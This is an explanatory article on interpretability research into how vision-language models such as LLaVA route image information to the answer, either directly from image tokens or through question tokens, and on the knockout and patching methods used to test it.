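# How image information reaches the answer in vision-language models: through the question tokens or directly from the image tokens

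## What are the two routes from an image to an answer?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of a living room and the question "Are the blinds up or down?", it might produce the word "down". Like any language model, it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary at the last position of its input, and a likely word becomes the answer. The photograph comes before the question in the input, so information about the blinds has to get from the image's positions to the last position. It can go there directly, or the words of the question, which stand in between, can take it up first and pass it on to the last position.

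To find out which route a model uses, researchers have to intervene in its internal computations. They have therefore studied models whose weights anyone can download, chiefly the LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL families, and they have not always agreed on the results. LLaVA is the example here because it has the simplest design of the three.

### From a photograph to a sequence

LLaVA has three parts: a vision encoder that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers), an adapter that converts those vectors into a form the language model can take, and the language model itself. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version, which used a single matrix as the adapter. Most of the later studies examine LLaVA-1.5, from *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which replaced that matrix with a small two-layer network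 and raised the image resolution to 336 by 336 pixels.

Software crops the living-room photograph to a square and resizes it, and the encoder then divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. The encoder is CLIP, a network trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) explains that every patch can exchange content with every other patch inside the encoder. The output vector for a patch of window can therefore reflect the wall and sofa around it. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the adapter then lengthens each of the 576 vectors from 1,024 numbers to 5,120, the length of a word vector in the larger LLaVA-1.5 model.

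Those 576 vectors are the image tokens. A text token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model looks up its starting vector in a fixed table. Image tokens have no entry in that table, so a patch that shows blinds does not enter the language model as the vector for "blinds" or any other word. According to *Process then Retrieve* (2026), image tokens are also already rich in meaning when they enter the language model, because the encoder has processed them, while text tokens acquire much of their meaning inside the model.

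The question becomes fewer than ten question tokens in this case. Template tokens, the fixed pieces of the chat format, surround the image and the question. Hugging Face's documentation page *LLaVa* gives the order for LLaVA-1.5: a marker for the user's turn, the image, a line break, the question, and a marker for the assistant's turn. The last marker ends in a colon, which is the final token of the input. This is the answer position (papers also call it the last token or the final token), from which the model produces the first word of the answer. The colon is itself a template token, and its starting vector is the same for every photograph and every question.

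The exact boundaries of the question matter for later experiments. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) count only the natural-language request as question tokens, leaving out role markers and the markers around the image. By that rule, the tokens of an instruction such as "Answer with a single word" count as question tokens because the instruction is part of the request, even though it mentions nothing in the picture.

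Image tokens make up nearly all of the sequence. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of about 2,022 image tokens and 11.3 question tokens per example in LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a later model that splits images into more pieces for higher resolution. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision keep the same basic layout. *RI-Prune* (2026) describes them as an encoder, a connector and a language model, with the system prompt first, then the images, then the question.

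### Layers, hidden states and the running sum

The language model passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers, 32 in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model and 40 in the larger. After each layer there is one vector at each position, the hidden state. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It adds to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state at some position after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention part at that position, and f(l) is the output of its feed-forward part. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps that make no difference to the argument.) Written out from the bottom, the hidden state after the last layer L is the starting vector plus everything that the layers have added:

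h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + f(1) + a(2) + f(2) + … + a(L) + f(L)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which the layers communicate. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. Because the vectors are long, a single hidden state can hold several kinds of content at once, including content about tokens at other positions.

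After the last layer, the model predicts the answer word using only the hidden state at the answer position. It multiplies this hidden state by an output matrix and turns the result into a probability for each word. If the model answers "down" because the blinds in the photograph are down, that information must be in this hidden state.

### Why attention is the only way across

Attention is the only part of the model that connects one position to another, as Zhang and colleagues note. The other part of each layer, the feed-forward part, works on each position separately, so its output at the colon depends only on what is already there. It can transform that content or use it to bring in knowledge from training.

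For each position, attention computes a score for every position it may read and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then computes a vector from the hidden state at each of those positions and adds the vectors together in proportion to their weights. "Reading" and "taking up" are shorthand for this weighted sum throughout. The result is multiplied by another matrix and added to the running sum of the position that did the reading. Each layer has many of these mechanisms, called heads, working in parallel with their own weights. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies. A large weight on an image token therefore shows that information moved from that token, but not what the information was.

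Each position can read only itself and earlier positions, because language models of this kind have a causal mask, a table of numbers that the model adds to the attention scores. The number is zero for the position itself and all earlier positions. For later positions it is minus infinity, which gives them an attention weight of exactly zero.

Because the image comes before the question, the mask lets question tokens attend to image tokens but not the reverse. The hidden states at the image positions are therefore the same in every layer, whether the user asks about the blinds or the colour of the sofa. The model cannot mark the window patches as relevant at those positions, so it can only select what matters at later ones.

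This depends on whether the image or the question comes first, which is a convention. When Liu and colleagues trained the first LLaVA, they randomly placed the image before or after the first question. When the image comes second, image tokens can attend to the question, but question tokens cannot attend to the image. Studies of the two routes mostly put the image first, and the definitions below assume that order.

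### The two routes on a short sequence

Suppose the input had only six positions, two for the image, three for the question and one for the answer.

| Position | What stands there | Positions it can read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image token, upper part of the window | 1 |
| 2 | Image token, lower part of the window | 1–2 |
| 3 | "blinds" | 1–3 |
| 4 | "up" | 1–4 |
| 5 | "down" | 1–5 |
| 6 | Final colon, the answer position | 1–6 |

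Positions 3, 4 and 5 can attend to positions 1 and 2, which links the image to the question. Position 6 can attend to positions 3, 4 and 5, which links the question to the answer position, and to positions 1 and 2, which links the image to the answer position. Salazar and colleagues also define their routes as sets of pairs in which one position attends to another.

In the direct route, information moves from the image tokens to the answer position without passing through the question tokens. In layer 20, for example, attention at the colon puts some weight on position 2 and adds content about the lower part of the window to the colon's running sum.

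The question route uses the other two links in sequence. Suppose the hidden state at "down" takes up content from position 2 in layer 10, and the colon receives that content by attending to "down" in layer 16. The order is fixed because attention in each layer uses the hidden states from the previous layer, so the colon can't receive what "down" takes up in layer 10 until layer 11. The content may also pass through several question tokens, for example from "blinds" to "down" and then to the colon, and this still counts as the question route.

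The same definitions can be put in terms of the running sum. The colon starts from a fixed vector, and its feed-forward parts work only on what is already there. Everything the picture contributes must therefore enter through the attention terms, and each of those splits by source:

a(l) at the answer position = part from image positions + part from question positions + part from template positions

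The first part is the direct route. The second is the last step of the question route, if the question positions have already taken up image content. Because the two parts are added together, a model can use both routes for the same answer, in different layers or in the same one.

Template tokens that come after the image, such as the line break or the assistant marker, are a third possible carrier of image information, because they can attend to the image and the answer position can attend to them. An experiment that treats image tokens and question tokens as the only possible carriers does not account for this route.

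LLaVA's training does not prescribe a route. The training objective scores the words of the assistant's answers and the point where each answer stops, so a model that gets "down" right receives the same score whichever route it uses. The route a trained model uses has to be found by experiment, for instance by blocking one of the three links and checking whether the answers get worse.

### Where content sits and where it came from

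Knowing which positions the answer position reads is different from knowing whether the content it gets there came from the picture or the words. At the bottom of the model, the first determines the second, because image positions hold image content and the hidden state at "down" holds only the word "down". A few layers up, the hidden state at a word can also hold content from the picture.

When a vision-language model is asked the same question about two photographs of the same room, one with the blinds up and one with them down, its weights and the starting vectors at the question positions are the same in both runs. If the hidden state at the question token "down" differs between the runs after layer 15, the difference must come from the image, so that position holds some visual information.

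A question's tokens can carry information about the image that the question's wording doesn't mention. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) reports that the tokens of the request "describe the image" come to hold a summary of the scene, even though the request is the same for every picture and names nothing in it.

A model may still be using the image when an experiment shows that its answer depends on the question positions. This dependence could have at least three causes. The question tokens may be carrying image content, which is the question route. They may be supplying the question itself, since even on the direct route the answer position needs the information that the user asked about the blinds and not the sofa. Or the model may be answering from the words alone, because "down" was the more common answer to such questions in training. The image plays no part only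 in this last case. Distinguishing these cases requires an experiment that changes the image while keeping the question the same, or at least one that checks what the question tokens contain.

Image positions are less ambiguous. The causal mask keeps them from attending to the question, so they contain only information from the image and any fixed text before it. When the answer position gets the state of the blinds from an image token, that information also originated in the image.

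Salazar and colleagues call the question route "text-mediated", and other papers describe information flowing from "text tokens" to the last token. These terms are not very helpful here, because "text" refers to where the content is held, and the content itself may be visual, such as the lower half of a window.

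## How can one tell which route a model uses?

Attention weights are the easiest evidence to collect, because the model computes them anyway. A researcher can run a model on the living-room photograph and record how much weight the colon puts on the image, question and template tokens in each layer. Kaduri and colleagues measured attention in InternVL2-76B while it described photographs. The words of the request made up less than 5% of the tokens but received over 60% of the attention. This suggests the question route but doesn't prove it, because a large weight doesn't show that the model used the information in those tokens.

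### What attention weights leave open

When the colon attends to a position, it receives the weight multiplied by a vector that the attention head computes from the hidden state there:

contribution of position j = weight on j × value vector of j

An attention weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06. A weight of 0.05 on a value vector of length 4 adds one of length 0.2, more than three times as long.

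Some image tokens receive large attention weights but contribute little. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls them visual attention sinks. They lie mostly in the background, and the same few patches receive large weights whether the word attending to them is "knife" or "cup". When the researchers stopped text tokens from attending to the sinks, performance hardly changed, but blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens lowered it significantly.

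How well an attention weight indicates a token's importance also depends on the layer. In *VisiPruner*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) blocked the 10% of image tokens that received the most attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested the model on GQA, a set of questions about real photographs. Blocking these tokens in the first two layers left the score unchanged at 62.0. Blocking them in layers 9 to 15 lowered it from 61.95 to 54.09, while blocking the least-attended 10% in those layers left it at 61.93. The weights therefore did identify the important tokens in the middle layers, but the blocking experiment was needed to show this.

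The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions is older than vision-language models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) showed that very different attention weights can give equivalent predictions in text models. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and showed that such alternative weights did poorly on a diagnostic test.

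One also cannot tell from a large attention weight on the question token "down" whether the colon token received information about the state of the blinds or only about the word itself.

### Attention knockout: does the answer need this link?

Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) to study how text models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They wanted to know which layers bring information from the company's name to the last position, and which bring information from the rest of the sentence. They stopped the last position from attending to one or the other and measured how much the probability of the correct word fell.

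Knockout writes minus infinity into more cells of the causal mask:

M(r, c) = −∞

Here r is the position that reads and c is a position it may no longer read. The change gives c an attention weight of exactly zero in every head of the chosen layers, and the remaining weights grow so that they again add up to one.

That last step also increases the weights on the positions that aren't blocked. Suppose the colon's attention weights are 0.2 on the image positions, 0.5 on the question positions and 0.3 on the template tokens, including the colon itself. If a researcher blocks the question positions, the other two weights double, to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

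In a vision-language model, the question route has two links, one from the image tokens to the question tokens and one from the question tokens to the answer position. A researcher can cut the route at either link. The direct route has only the link from the image tokens to the answer position, so a researcher has to cut it there.

If a researcher blocks a link in only one layer, the same information can cross in another. Geva and colleagues call this leakage. To reduce it, they blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and five at a time in GPT-J, which has 28. Plotting the effect of blocking as this window moves up through the model shows roughly where the link matters.

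Zhang and colleagues also used a nine-layer window for LLaVA and tested sizes from one to fifteen layers. The overall pattern held, but wider windows produced larger drops, and two separate drops for the link from image to question gradually merged into one. A wide window is therefore more sensitive but less precise about depth. Kaduri and colleagues instead blocked a link from one layer through the last, and varied the starting layer. Salazar and colleagues blocked links in all layers at once, which tests whether the model can do without a link but does not show at which layers it matters.

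**How to measure the damage.** Zhang and colleagues use the relative change in the probability of the answer:

relative change = 100 × (p2 − p1) / p1

Here p1 is a word's probability before the knockout, and p2 is the same word's probability after it. If the probability of "down" falls from 0.80 to 0.56, the relative change is 100 × (0.56 − 0.80) / 0.80 = −30%.

A probability of 0.56 is more than half, so "down" is still the most likely word and the model still answers correctly. The knockout therefore does not lower accuracy. This matters when comparing papers, because Salazar and colleagues report changes in accuracy.

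Longer answers need a different measure. Kaduri and colleagues used a language model to list the objects in descriptions generated before and after the knockout, then scored the overlap between the two lists from 0 to 1. Even knockouts that changed very little scored only about 0.8, mainly because matching objects between two free-form descriptions is ambiguous. A score of 0.4 is therefore about half the realistic maximum.

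A drop shows that the model did worse without the link, but not that the link carried image content. The model may have done worse because the colon no longer received information from the question.

Blocking attention can also lower a model's score by disturbing attention itself. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Fan and colleagues blocked all attention from text tokens to image tokens in the first two layers, and the GQA score fell from 61.95 to 57.41. They then moved all the weight that normally goes to the image onto a single, randomly chosen image token. The text tokens could now read only one of the 576 patches in those layers, but the score returned to 61.98. The drop therefore came from removing a place for the attention to go, and the content of the other 575 patches made no difference. In the middle layers, the score was 51.73 with plain blocking and 49.42 with the weight on one token, so there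 the model was missing image content. Without a control like this, a drop in score after blocking attention in the earliest layers is weak evidence that image content moves to the text tokens in those layers.

If blocking a link causes no drop in performance, the model may not be using it, or the image content may have reached the answer position another way. It could have passed through the template tokens, which Salazar and colleagues did not block in their knockout experiments. In a conversation, it could also have come through earlier turns. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes a set-up in which the current question can't attend to the image, but the model's stored states from a previous turn still contain image information.

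That paper also specifies that a knockout measures how much accuracy changes when access to the image is removed, not how often the model uses that access in an undisturbed run. If the question tokens can supply the same information when the direct link is cut, knocking out that link won't change accuracy, however much the model normally relies on it.

### Paired patching: which source does the answer follow?

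Patching leaves every link open and changes the content at one end. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the advantage with the sentences "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are in English and about the location of a landmark. Replacing hidden states in one run with those from the other changes only the landmark's identity, whereas deleting them would also remove the information that the text is in English and about a landmark's location.

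For a vision-language model, the two inputs share a question but have different images and different answers. For example, photograph A shows the blinds up and photograph B shows them down.

1. Run the model on photograph B and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on photograph A with the same question.
3. At a chosen layer, replace the hidden states at one group of positions with the saved ones from B.
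4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the probability of "down".

Salazar and colleagues did this separately for the image tokens, the question tokens and the answer position. They never replaced template tokens or the markers around the image. The drawn images in each pair differ only in the shape, its position or its relation to a second shape. For questions about left and right in real photographs, they mirrored the photograph, which swaps the correct answer and changes almost nothing else.

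Their pairs for recognising objects in real photographs are less closely matched. Each pair consists of two different photographs with the same question, such as "What is the person holding?", so the person, background and light differ as well as the object. For every type of pair, the researchers kept only those for which the model answered correctly on both images, because otherwise there might be no correct content to transfer.

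The restoration score puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

restoration score = [P(other answer, patched) − P(other answer, original)] / [P(other answer, other image) − P(other answer, original)]

"Other answer" means the correct answer for the other image, here "down". Suppose the model gives "down" a probability of 0.02 for photograph A and 0.92 for photograph B. Patching the run on A raises the probability of "down" to 0.47. The score is (0.47 − 0.02) / (0.92 − 0.02) = 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5, so the patch produced half of the possible shift.

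An average score of 0.5 over many pairs can mean that every pair shifted halfway, or that half of them switched completely while the rest did not move. To distinguish these cases, Salazar and colleagues also counted how often the most likely word was the original answer, the other image's answer or something else. They clipped scores to the range from 0 to 1, so a patch that makes the other answer less likely scores 0, the same as one that does nothing.

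A researcher can replace the question states in one layer or in every layer. If the states are replaced only in layer 10, the question tokens can still take in information from photograph A in later layers, which may dilute some of the inserted content before it reaches the colon. Replacing the states in every layer prevents this. The image tokens then hold "blinds up" throughout, while the question tokens hold whatever they took up from the photograph with the blinds down. If the model answers "down", it used the information in the question tokens, and if it answers "up", it used the information in the image tokens. Salazar and colleagues used both versions, and also tried replacing three neighbouring layers at a time, which gave the same pattern as single layers.

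### Why the layer matters

Some results of single-layer patching follow from the model's design, whichever route it uses. Before the first layer, the question positions are identical in both runs, so replacing them gives a score of exactly 0. Replacing all the image tokens there is equivalent to swapping the photograph and gives 1. After the last layer, only the answer position still affects the answer, so replacing its state gives 1 and replacing anything else gives 0.

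The layers in between are the informative ones. In an idealised model, where all the relevant content moves at once, the scores would look like this:

| Layer at which the states are replaced | Image tokens | Question tokens | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any content has moved | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle layers, question route (question tokens hold the content, the colon has not read it yet) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
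| Middle layers, direct route (the colon has not read the image tokens yet) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the colon has read the content | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two routes differ only in the middle rows. If patching the question tokens in an early layer has no effect, that doesn't show which route the model uses, because no image content could have reached those tokens yet. A score near 0 at the question tokens in every layer, however, counts against the question route. In real models the transfers take several layers, so the curves overlap.

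Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, illustrate how much the effect of patching a hidden state can depend on the layer. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square on one side of another. They replaced the hidden state at the answer position, one layer at a time, with the state from a run that used different colours and asked about a different direction. Up to layer 19, the patch had no effect. From layer 23 onward, the model gave the other run's answer.

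Between those points, in layers 20 to 22, the patched model gave neither of the two expected answers. For example, when the original answer was "red", for the square on the left, and the other run's answer was "black", for the third square, the patched model answered "blue", the colour of the third square in the original image. The replaced state evidently encoded which square to look up but not yet its colour.

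A restoration score measures only the probability of the other image's answer ("black"), so it would be close to 0 in those layers even though the patch changed the answer completely. The result also means that a hidden state can matter by directing what the model looks up, without holding the answer. An experiment can separate these two cases only if they lead to different words, as they do in this one.

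### Noise-image patching: are the question states enough?

Paired patching can give a score of 0 at the question tokens even when they hold the right content, if the model takes its answer from the image tokens instead. A researcher has to remove the competing content from the image tokens to find out what the question tokens could do alone.

Salazar and colleagues ran the model on the real image and saved the hidden states at the question positions in every layer. They then ran it with the same question on an image of random pixels and inserted the saved states in every layer. The image tokens in this second run contain only noise, so if the model still answers "down" about the blinds, either the information came from the question states or the model guessed from the wording of the question.

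To rule out guessing, one needs the model's accuracy without any useful image. With a black image and no patching, Qwen3-VL-4B was right on 24% to 25% of the questions about drawn shapes, which is about what chance would give with four possible answers.

The restoration score works here too, with the noise run as the starting point and the run on the real image as the target, but it can mislead. In one task the model had to name the position of a single shape, and only "top", "bottom", "left" and "right" counted as answers. With the question states inserted, the score was only 0.08 because the most likely word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, which left little probability for the four allowed words. Among those four, however, the correct one ranked first every time. On the noise image without the inserted states, the most likely word was always "now". The question states clearly held the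 position of the shape, despite the low score.

The replacement image also makes some difference. For objects in real photographs, the model recovered 81.9% of the answers with a noise image and 91.7% with a black or white one. For spatial relations, results with the three images differed by less than a percentage point. The exact percentages are probably not worth reading much into.

### Needed, used and sufficient

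The three interventions test different things, and it is easy to run them together:

| Method | What the researcher changes | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout | Blocks a link | Whether the answer needs that link |
| Paired patching | Makes two groups of positions hold conflicting content | Which source the answer follows |
| Noise-image patching | Leaves image content only in the question states | Whether those states are enough |

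Suppose the colon normally gets the state of the blinds from the image tokens, but the question tokens also carry it. Blocking the direct link doesn't change the answer, because the colon can get the same information from the question tokens. Replacing the question states with those from the other photograph doesn't change it either, because the colon still gets the state of the blinds from the image tokens. Inserting the original question states into a run on a noise image restores the correct answer. So the model normally uses the direct link, although it could answer from the question states alone. Salazar and colleagues found very nearly this combination for object recognition.

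Heimersheim and Nanda describe the general problem in terms of logic gates. If either of two components is enough (an OR gate), disabling only one has no effect, so a researcher who disables them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. If both are necessary (an AND gate), disabling either one impairs the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. An answer that combines content from the image tokens with different content from the question tokens would behave like an AND gate. Either knockout would impair the answer, and patching either group of tokens alone might do little to restore it.

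Of the three terms, "used" has the weakest support. Paired patching is closer to normal operation than knockout, since every link stays open and every inserted state comes from a real run. But it combines image tokens and question tokens from different photographs, which never happens in an ordinary run. The experiment shows which group determines the answer when the two disagree, and from this one infers that the model also relies on that group when they agree. If both groups normally contribute, the other group's contribution will be hard to detect. For finer questions like this, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, in which a replaced state affects only one chosen component. A researcher could then change what the colon receives from the question tokens without changing anything else that depends on them.

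### The logit lens: which word does a hidden state favour?

The logit lens changes nothing in the model. It takes the last step of the computation, from hidden state to word probabilities, and applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

P(l) = softmax(E × h(l))

Here E is the output matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If "down" has a probability near 0 at the colon after layer 15 and 0.6 after layer 22, the model formed the answer between those layers.

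Zhang and colleagues applied this to the answer position in every layer of LLaVA. They tracked each answer with and without a capital letter, because "Down" and "down" are separate entries in the vocabulary, and one may score higher in an intermediate state while the final answer uses the other.

The lens can help show at which layer a transfer happens once a knockout has located it, but it can't identify the route by itself. A rise in "down" at the colon looks the same whether the content came from the image tokens or the question tokens. A readable word also may not come from the picture. Fan and colleagues found that for a question beginning "How many cars", the state at the answer position in layer 10 favoured the word "number", which reflects the type of question rather than anything about the cars.

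A failure to find a word is even less conclusive. The output matrix fits the states after the last layer, and Geva and colleagues warn that in early layers the lens only approximates what a state contains. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), which uses the lens on vision-language models, lists the same limitation. Geva and colleagues also looked at cases in which attention at the last position produced the right word as its top candidate. When they applied the lens to the hidden state of the subject (such as "Beats Music") from which attention had drawn the word, the right word ranked about 1,000th on average in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The colon could therefore get its answer from a question token even if "down" ranks only 1,000th there.

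## What happens when the answer position cannot read the question, or cannot read the image?

In November 2024, Zhang and colleagues used attention knockout to stop LLaVA's answer position from reading the question tokens and, in a separate test, the image tokens. Blocking the question tokens made the correct answer up to 30% less probable, while blocking the image tokens made almost no difference. They concluded that image information reaches the answer through the question tokens. The paper appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, and later studies have narrowed its conclusion.

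### Four models and six kinds of question

Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and two newer models, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B and Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B. All four use the same CLIP encoder and were trained on similar public data. The first three are built on the language model Vicuna and the fourth on Llama 3. The two newer models also split each image into pieces for higher resolution, which gives them more image tokens. The main case is LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, while the other three have 32.

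The questions came from *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019), which generated them by program from scene graphs, annotated lists of the objects in a photograph with their attributes and relations. The program filled in 524 question patterns from these annotations. When a question needed a false detail, the program picked a plausible one, for example asking whether a girl who is eating cake is eating ice cream. Hudson and Manning then cut the set from 22 million questions to 1.7 million so that guessing the most common answer would succeed less often. A network that saw only the questions still got 42.1% right, compared with 89.3% for people.

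GQA's questions fall into 15 groups by form and subject, and Zhang and colleagues used six of them:

| Type | What the model has to do | Example | Items | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChooseAttr | Pick one of two attributes | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | 1,000 | Wood |
| ChooseCat | Pick one of two objects | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | 1,000 | Bed |
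| ChooseRel | Pick one of two spatial relations | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | 964 | Right |
| CompareAttr | Say what two objects share | What is common to the bike and the dog? | 570 | Color |
| LogicalObj | Check whether objects are present | Are there either women or men that are running? | 991 | No |
| QueryAttr | Say where something is | In which part of the image is the dog? | 1,000 | Left |

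"Are the blinds up or down?" would fit the first type.

The selection favoured questions that LLaVA handles well. Zhang and colleagues first dropped simple yes/no checks such as "Is the apple red?" as too easy. They then kept the groups in which LLaVA-1.5-13B scored above 80%: ChooseAttr (90.17%), ChooseCat (92.03%), ChooseRel (87.19%) and LogicalObj (88.92%). CompareAttr and QueryAttr averaged only about 71%, so they took one high-scoring subtype from each, which is why QueryAttr contains only questions about position.

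Within each type, they sampled up to 1,000 items that LLaVA-1.5-13B answered correctly. Each of the four models got more than 95% of the resulting 5,525 items right, and they excluded the items a model got wrong from that model's analysis. This is sensible because a change in the probability of a wrong answer would be weak evidence of how image information reaches a right one, but it limits the results to cases where the models answered correctly.

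### What each knockout did

Zhang and colleagues stopped the answer position, the final colon, from attending to the question positions, the image positions or itself, in nine neighbouring layers at a time. For each window of layers, they recorded the relative change in the answer's probability.

Blocking the question lowered the probability in all six types, mainly when the window covered the middle layers. The largest drop, about 30%, was in ChooseAttr. The maximum drops in the other types were roughly 18% in ChooseRel, 16% in CompareAttr, 14% in ChooseCat and QueryAttr, and 7% in LogicalObj.

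These are moderate effects. A model that was confident to begin with would still give the same answer after a 30% drop.

Blocking the answer position from reading the image had no significant effect in five of the six types. In QueryAttr it caused a slight drop, which Zhang and colleagues consider negligible compared with the image's effect through the question.

Blocking the colon, the last position, from attending to itself changed almost nothing. This shows only that attention at the colon does not have to read the colon's own state again, because the colon's running sum still holds everything that earlier layers added. It does not establish Zhang and colleagues' inference that the last position lacks the information the prediction depends on.

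Blocking the colon's attention to itself is more useful as a control. Blocking attention to any position increases the weights on all the others, and here that increase did no visible harm. The drops from blocking the question are therefore less likely to be a side effect of the intervention. This control is weak, however, if the colon's attention weight on itself is normally small, because blocking it would then barely change the other weights.

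### How well the result held up

Zhang and colleagues varied the window size for ChooseAttr on LLaVA-1.5-13B and found the same pattern at every width, but the size of the drop depended on the width. Blocking the question in a single layer caused a drop of less than 3%, compared with up to roughly 60% for 15 layers.

The 30% is therefore not a fixed share of the answer that comes from the question. It belongs to a window of nine layers. It is also larger than the single-layer results would suggest. If each of nine layers cost 3% and the losses simply compounded, the total would be

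1 − 0.97⁹ ≈ 0.24

or 24%. One possible reason for the difference is that neighbouring layers read much the same content, so that each can stand in for another. Another is that a probability close to 1 hardly moves until the evidence for the answer has weakened considerably. The knockout cannot separate these explanations.

The model's tokenizer splits some answers into several tokens, and the main results track only the first. A second check measured the last token instead and found similar curves for all six types.

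The researchers also tested OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, two datasets whose questions require knowledge beyond the picture. They had avoided such questions because recalling facts might complicate the analysis. The same pattern appeared, and blocking the question caused drops of at most roughly 12% and 25%.

As a last check, Zhang and colleagues ran everything on the other three models. They published these results as curves, so the numbers below are approximate upper limits, except for the 30%, which they state themselves.

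| Largest drop from blocking the question (%) | LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChooseAttr | 30 | 40 | 50 | 6 |
| ChooseCat | 14 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| ChooseRel | 18 | 30 | 18 | 8 |
| CompareAttr | 16 | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| LogicalObj | 7 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| QueryAttr | 14 | 16 | 6 | 6 |

Zhang and colleagues describe all three models as consistent with the main one. This seems fair for the two Vicuna models but a bit generous for the Llama 3 model, where no type lost more than about 10% and two lost 3% or less. The question link may still matter more than the image link there, but the model could do without either of them for nine layers at a time. Perhaps the colon got the information in other layers or from template tokens.

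### What the missing drop does and doesn't mean

The narrow conclusion is well supported. On these questions, LLaVA rarely needs its answer position to read the image.

The image still matters. *Nüwa* (2026), a paper about discarding image tokens to save computation, includes a separate test of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which had a baseline accuracy of 61.9% on GQA. Blocking the last position from the image in layers 8 to 15 left accuracy at 62.47%, but blocking the other text tokens from the image in the same layers reduced it to 53.32%. Those layers therefore brought in useful image content through the other text tokens rather than the last position. Zhang and colleagues' second experiment also found far larger drops when the question tokens could not read the image.

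The model may still use the direct link even though the knockout caused no drop, since the colon may have taken the same information from the question tokens instead. Later patching results from Salazar and colleagues suggest that something like this happens when models name objects.

Another possible explanation is that the colon reads the image in layers outside the nine-layer window. To prevent this, Salazar and colleagues blocked the link in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Across ten sets of questions about drawn shapes and photographs, accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.4 percentage points. Reading the image in other layers therefore can't explain most of the missing drop in accuracy, at least on those questions. Compensation through the question tokens still can, because blocking the link in every layer doesn't prevent it.

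The strongest reason not to generalise comes from a different kind of task. *Nüwa* also tested RefCOCO, in which the model reads a description of an object and has to give its location in the picture as a box. The test divided the 32 layers into four blocks of eight and cut the link from the image to the last position in one block at a time:

| Layers in which the last position cannot read the image | GQA accuracy (%) | RefCOCO accuracy (%) |
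|---|---|---|
| None | 61.90 | 58.30 |
| 0–7 | 62.55 | 57.85 |
| 8–15 | 62.47 | 2.01 |
| 16–23 | 61.32 | 64.52 |
| 24–31 | 62.12 | 59.10 |

Knocking out the direct link in layers 8 to 15 has no effect on GQA accuracy, but it almost completely destroys the same LLaVA model's ability to locate objects. LLaVA can therefore use this link, and for some answers it has no adequate substitute. This is probably because a box requires precise coordinates, while an answer like "left" or "wood" requires very little detail. The link can also hurt accuracy, since the same knockout in the next block of layers improved RefCOCO accuracy by about six points. *Nüwa* attributes this gain to later visual information interfering with the position, but that is a guess.

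Unlike Zhang and colleagues' results, the GQA column reports accuracy and includes questions that the model got wrong. The lack of a drop is therefore not just a result of choosing easy questions or measuring probabilities.

### Questions that suit the question route

The choice of questions still limits the result. In ChooseAttr, ChooseCat and ChooseRel, which make up 2,964 of the 5,525 items (54%), the correct answer is one of two options given in the question. Blocking the question therefore cuts the colon off from the options and the rest of the wording, as well as from any image content that the question tokens have taken up. The 30% drop combines all of these losses. Zhang and colleagues found that losing the options accounted for most of the drop in ChooseAttr and ChooseCat.

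So the drop from blocking the question isn't by itself evidence that visual information reaches the answer through the question tokens. That also requires evidence that the information moves from the image to the question tokens.

The 80% threshold also excluded open questions about categories and relations, on which LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged only 62.88% and 52.84%. These groups cover questions that require the model to name something it sees, such as "What animal is in the box?" None of the six remaining types asks for the name of an object or a colour that the question does not already offer. Salazar and colleagues later found signs of the direct route when their model had to name an object without a list of options, and adding a list to the prompt moved the model towards the question route. Zhang and colleagues' sample was therefore poorly suited to detecting direct reading, although the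 knockout might still have shown nothing if they had included such questions, for the reason already given.

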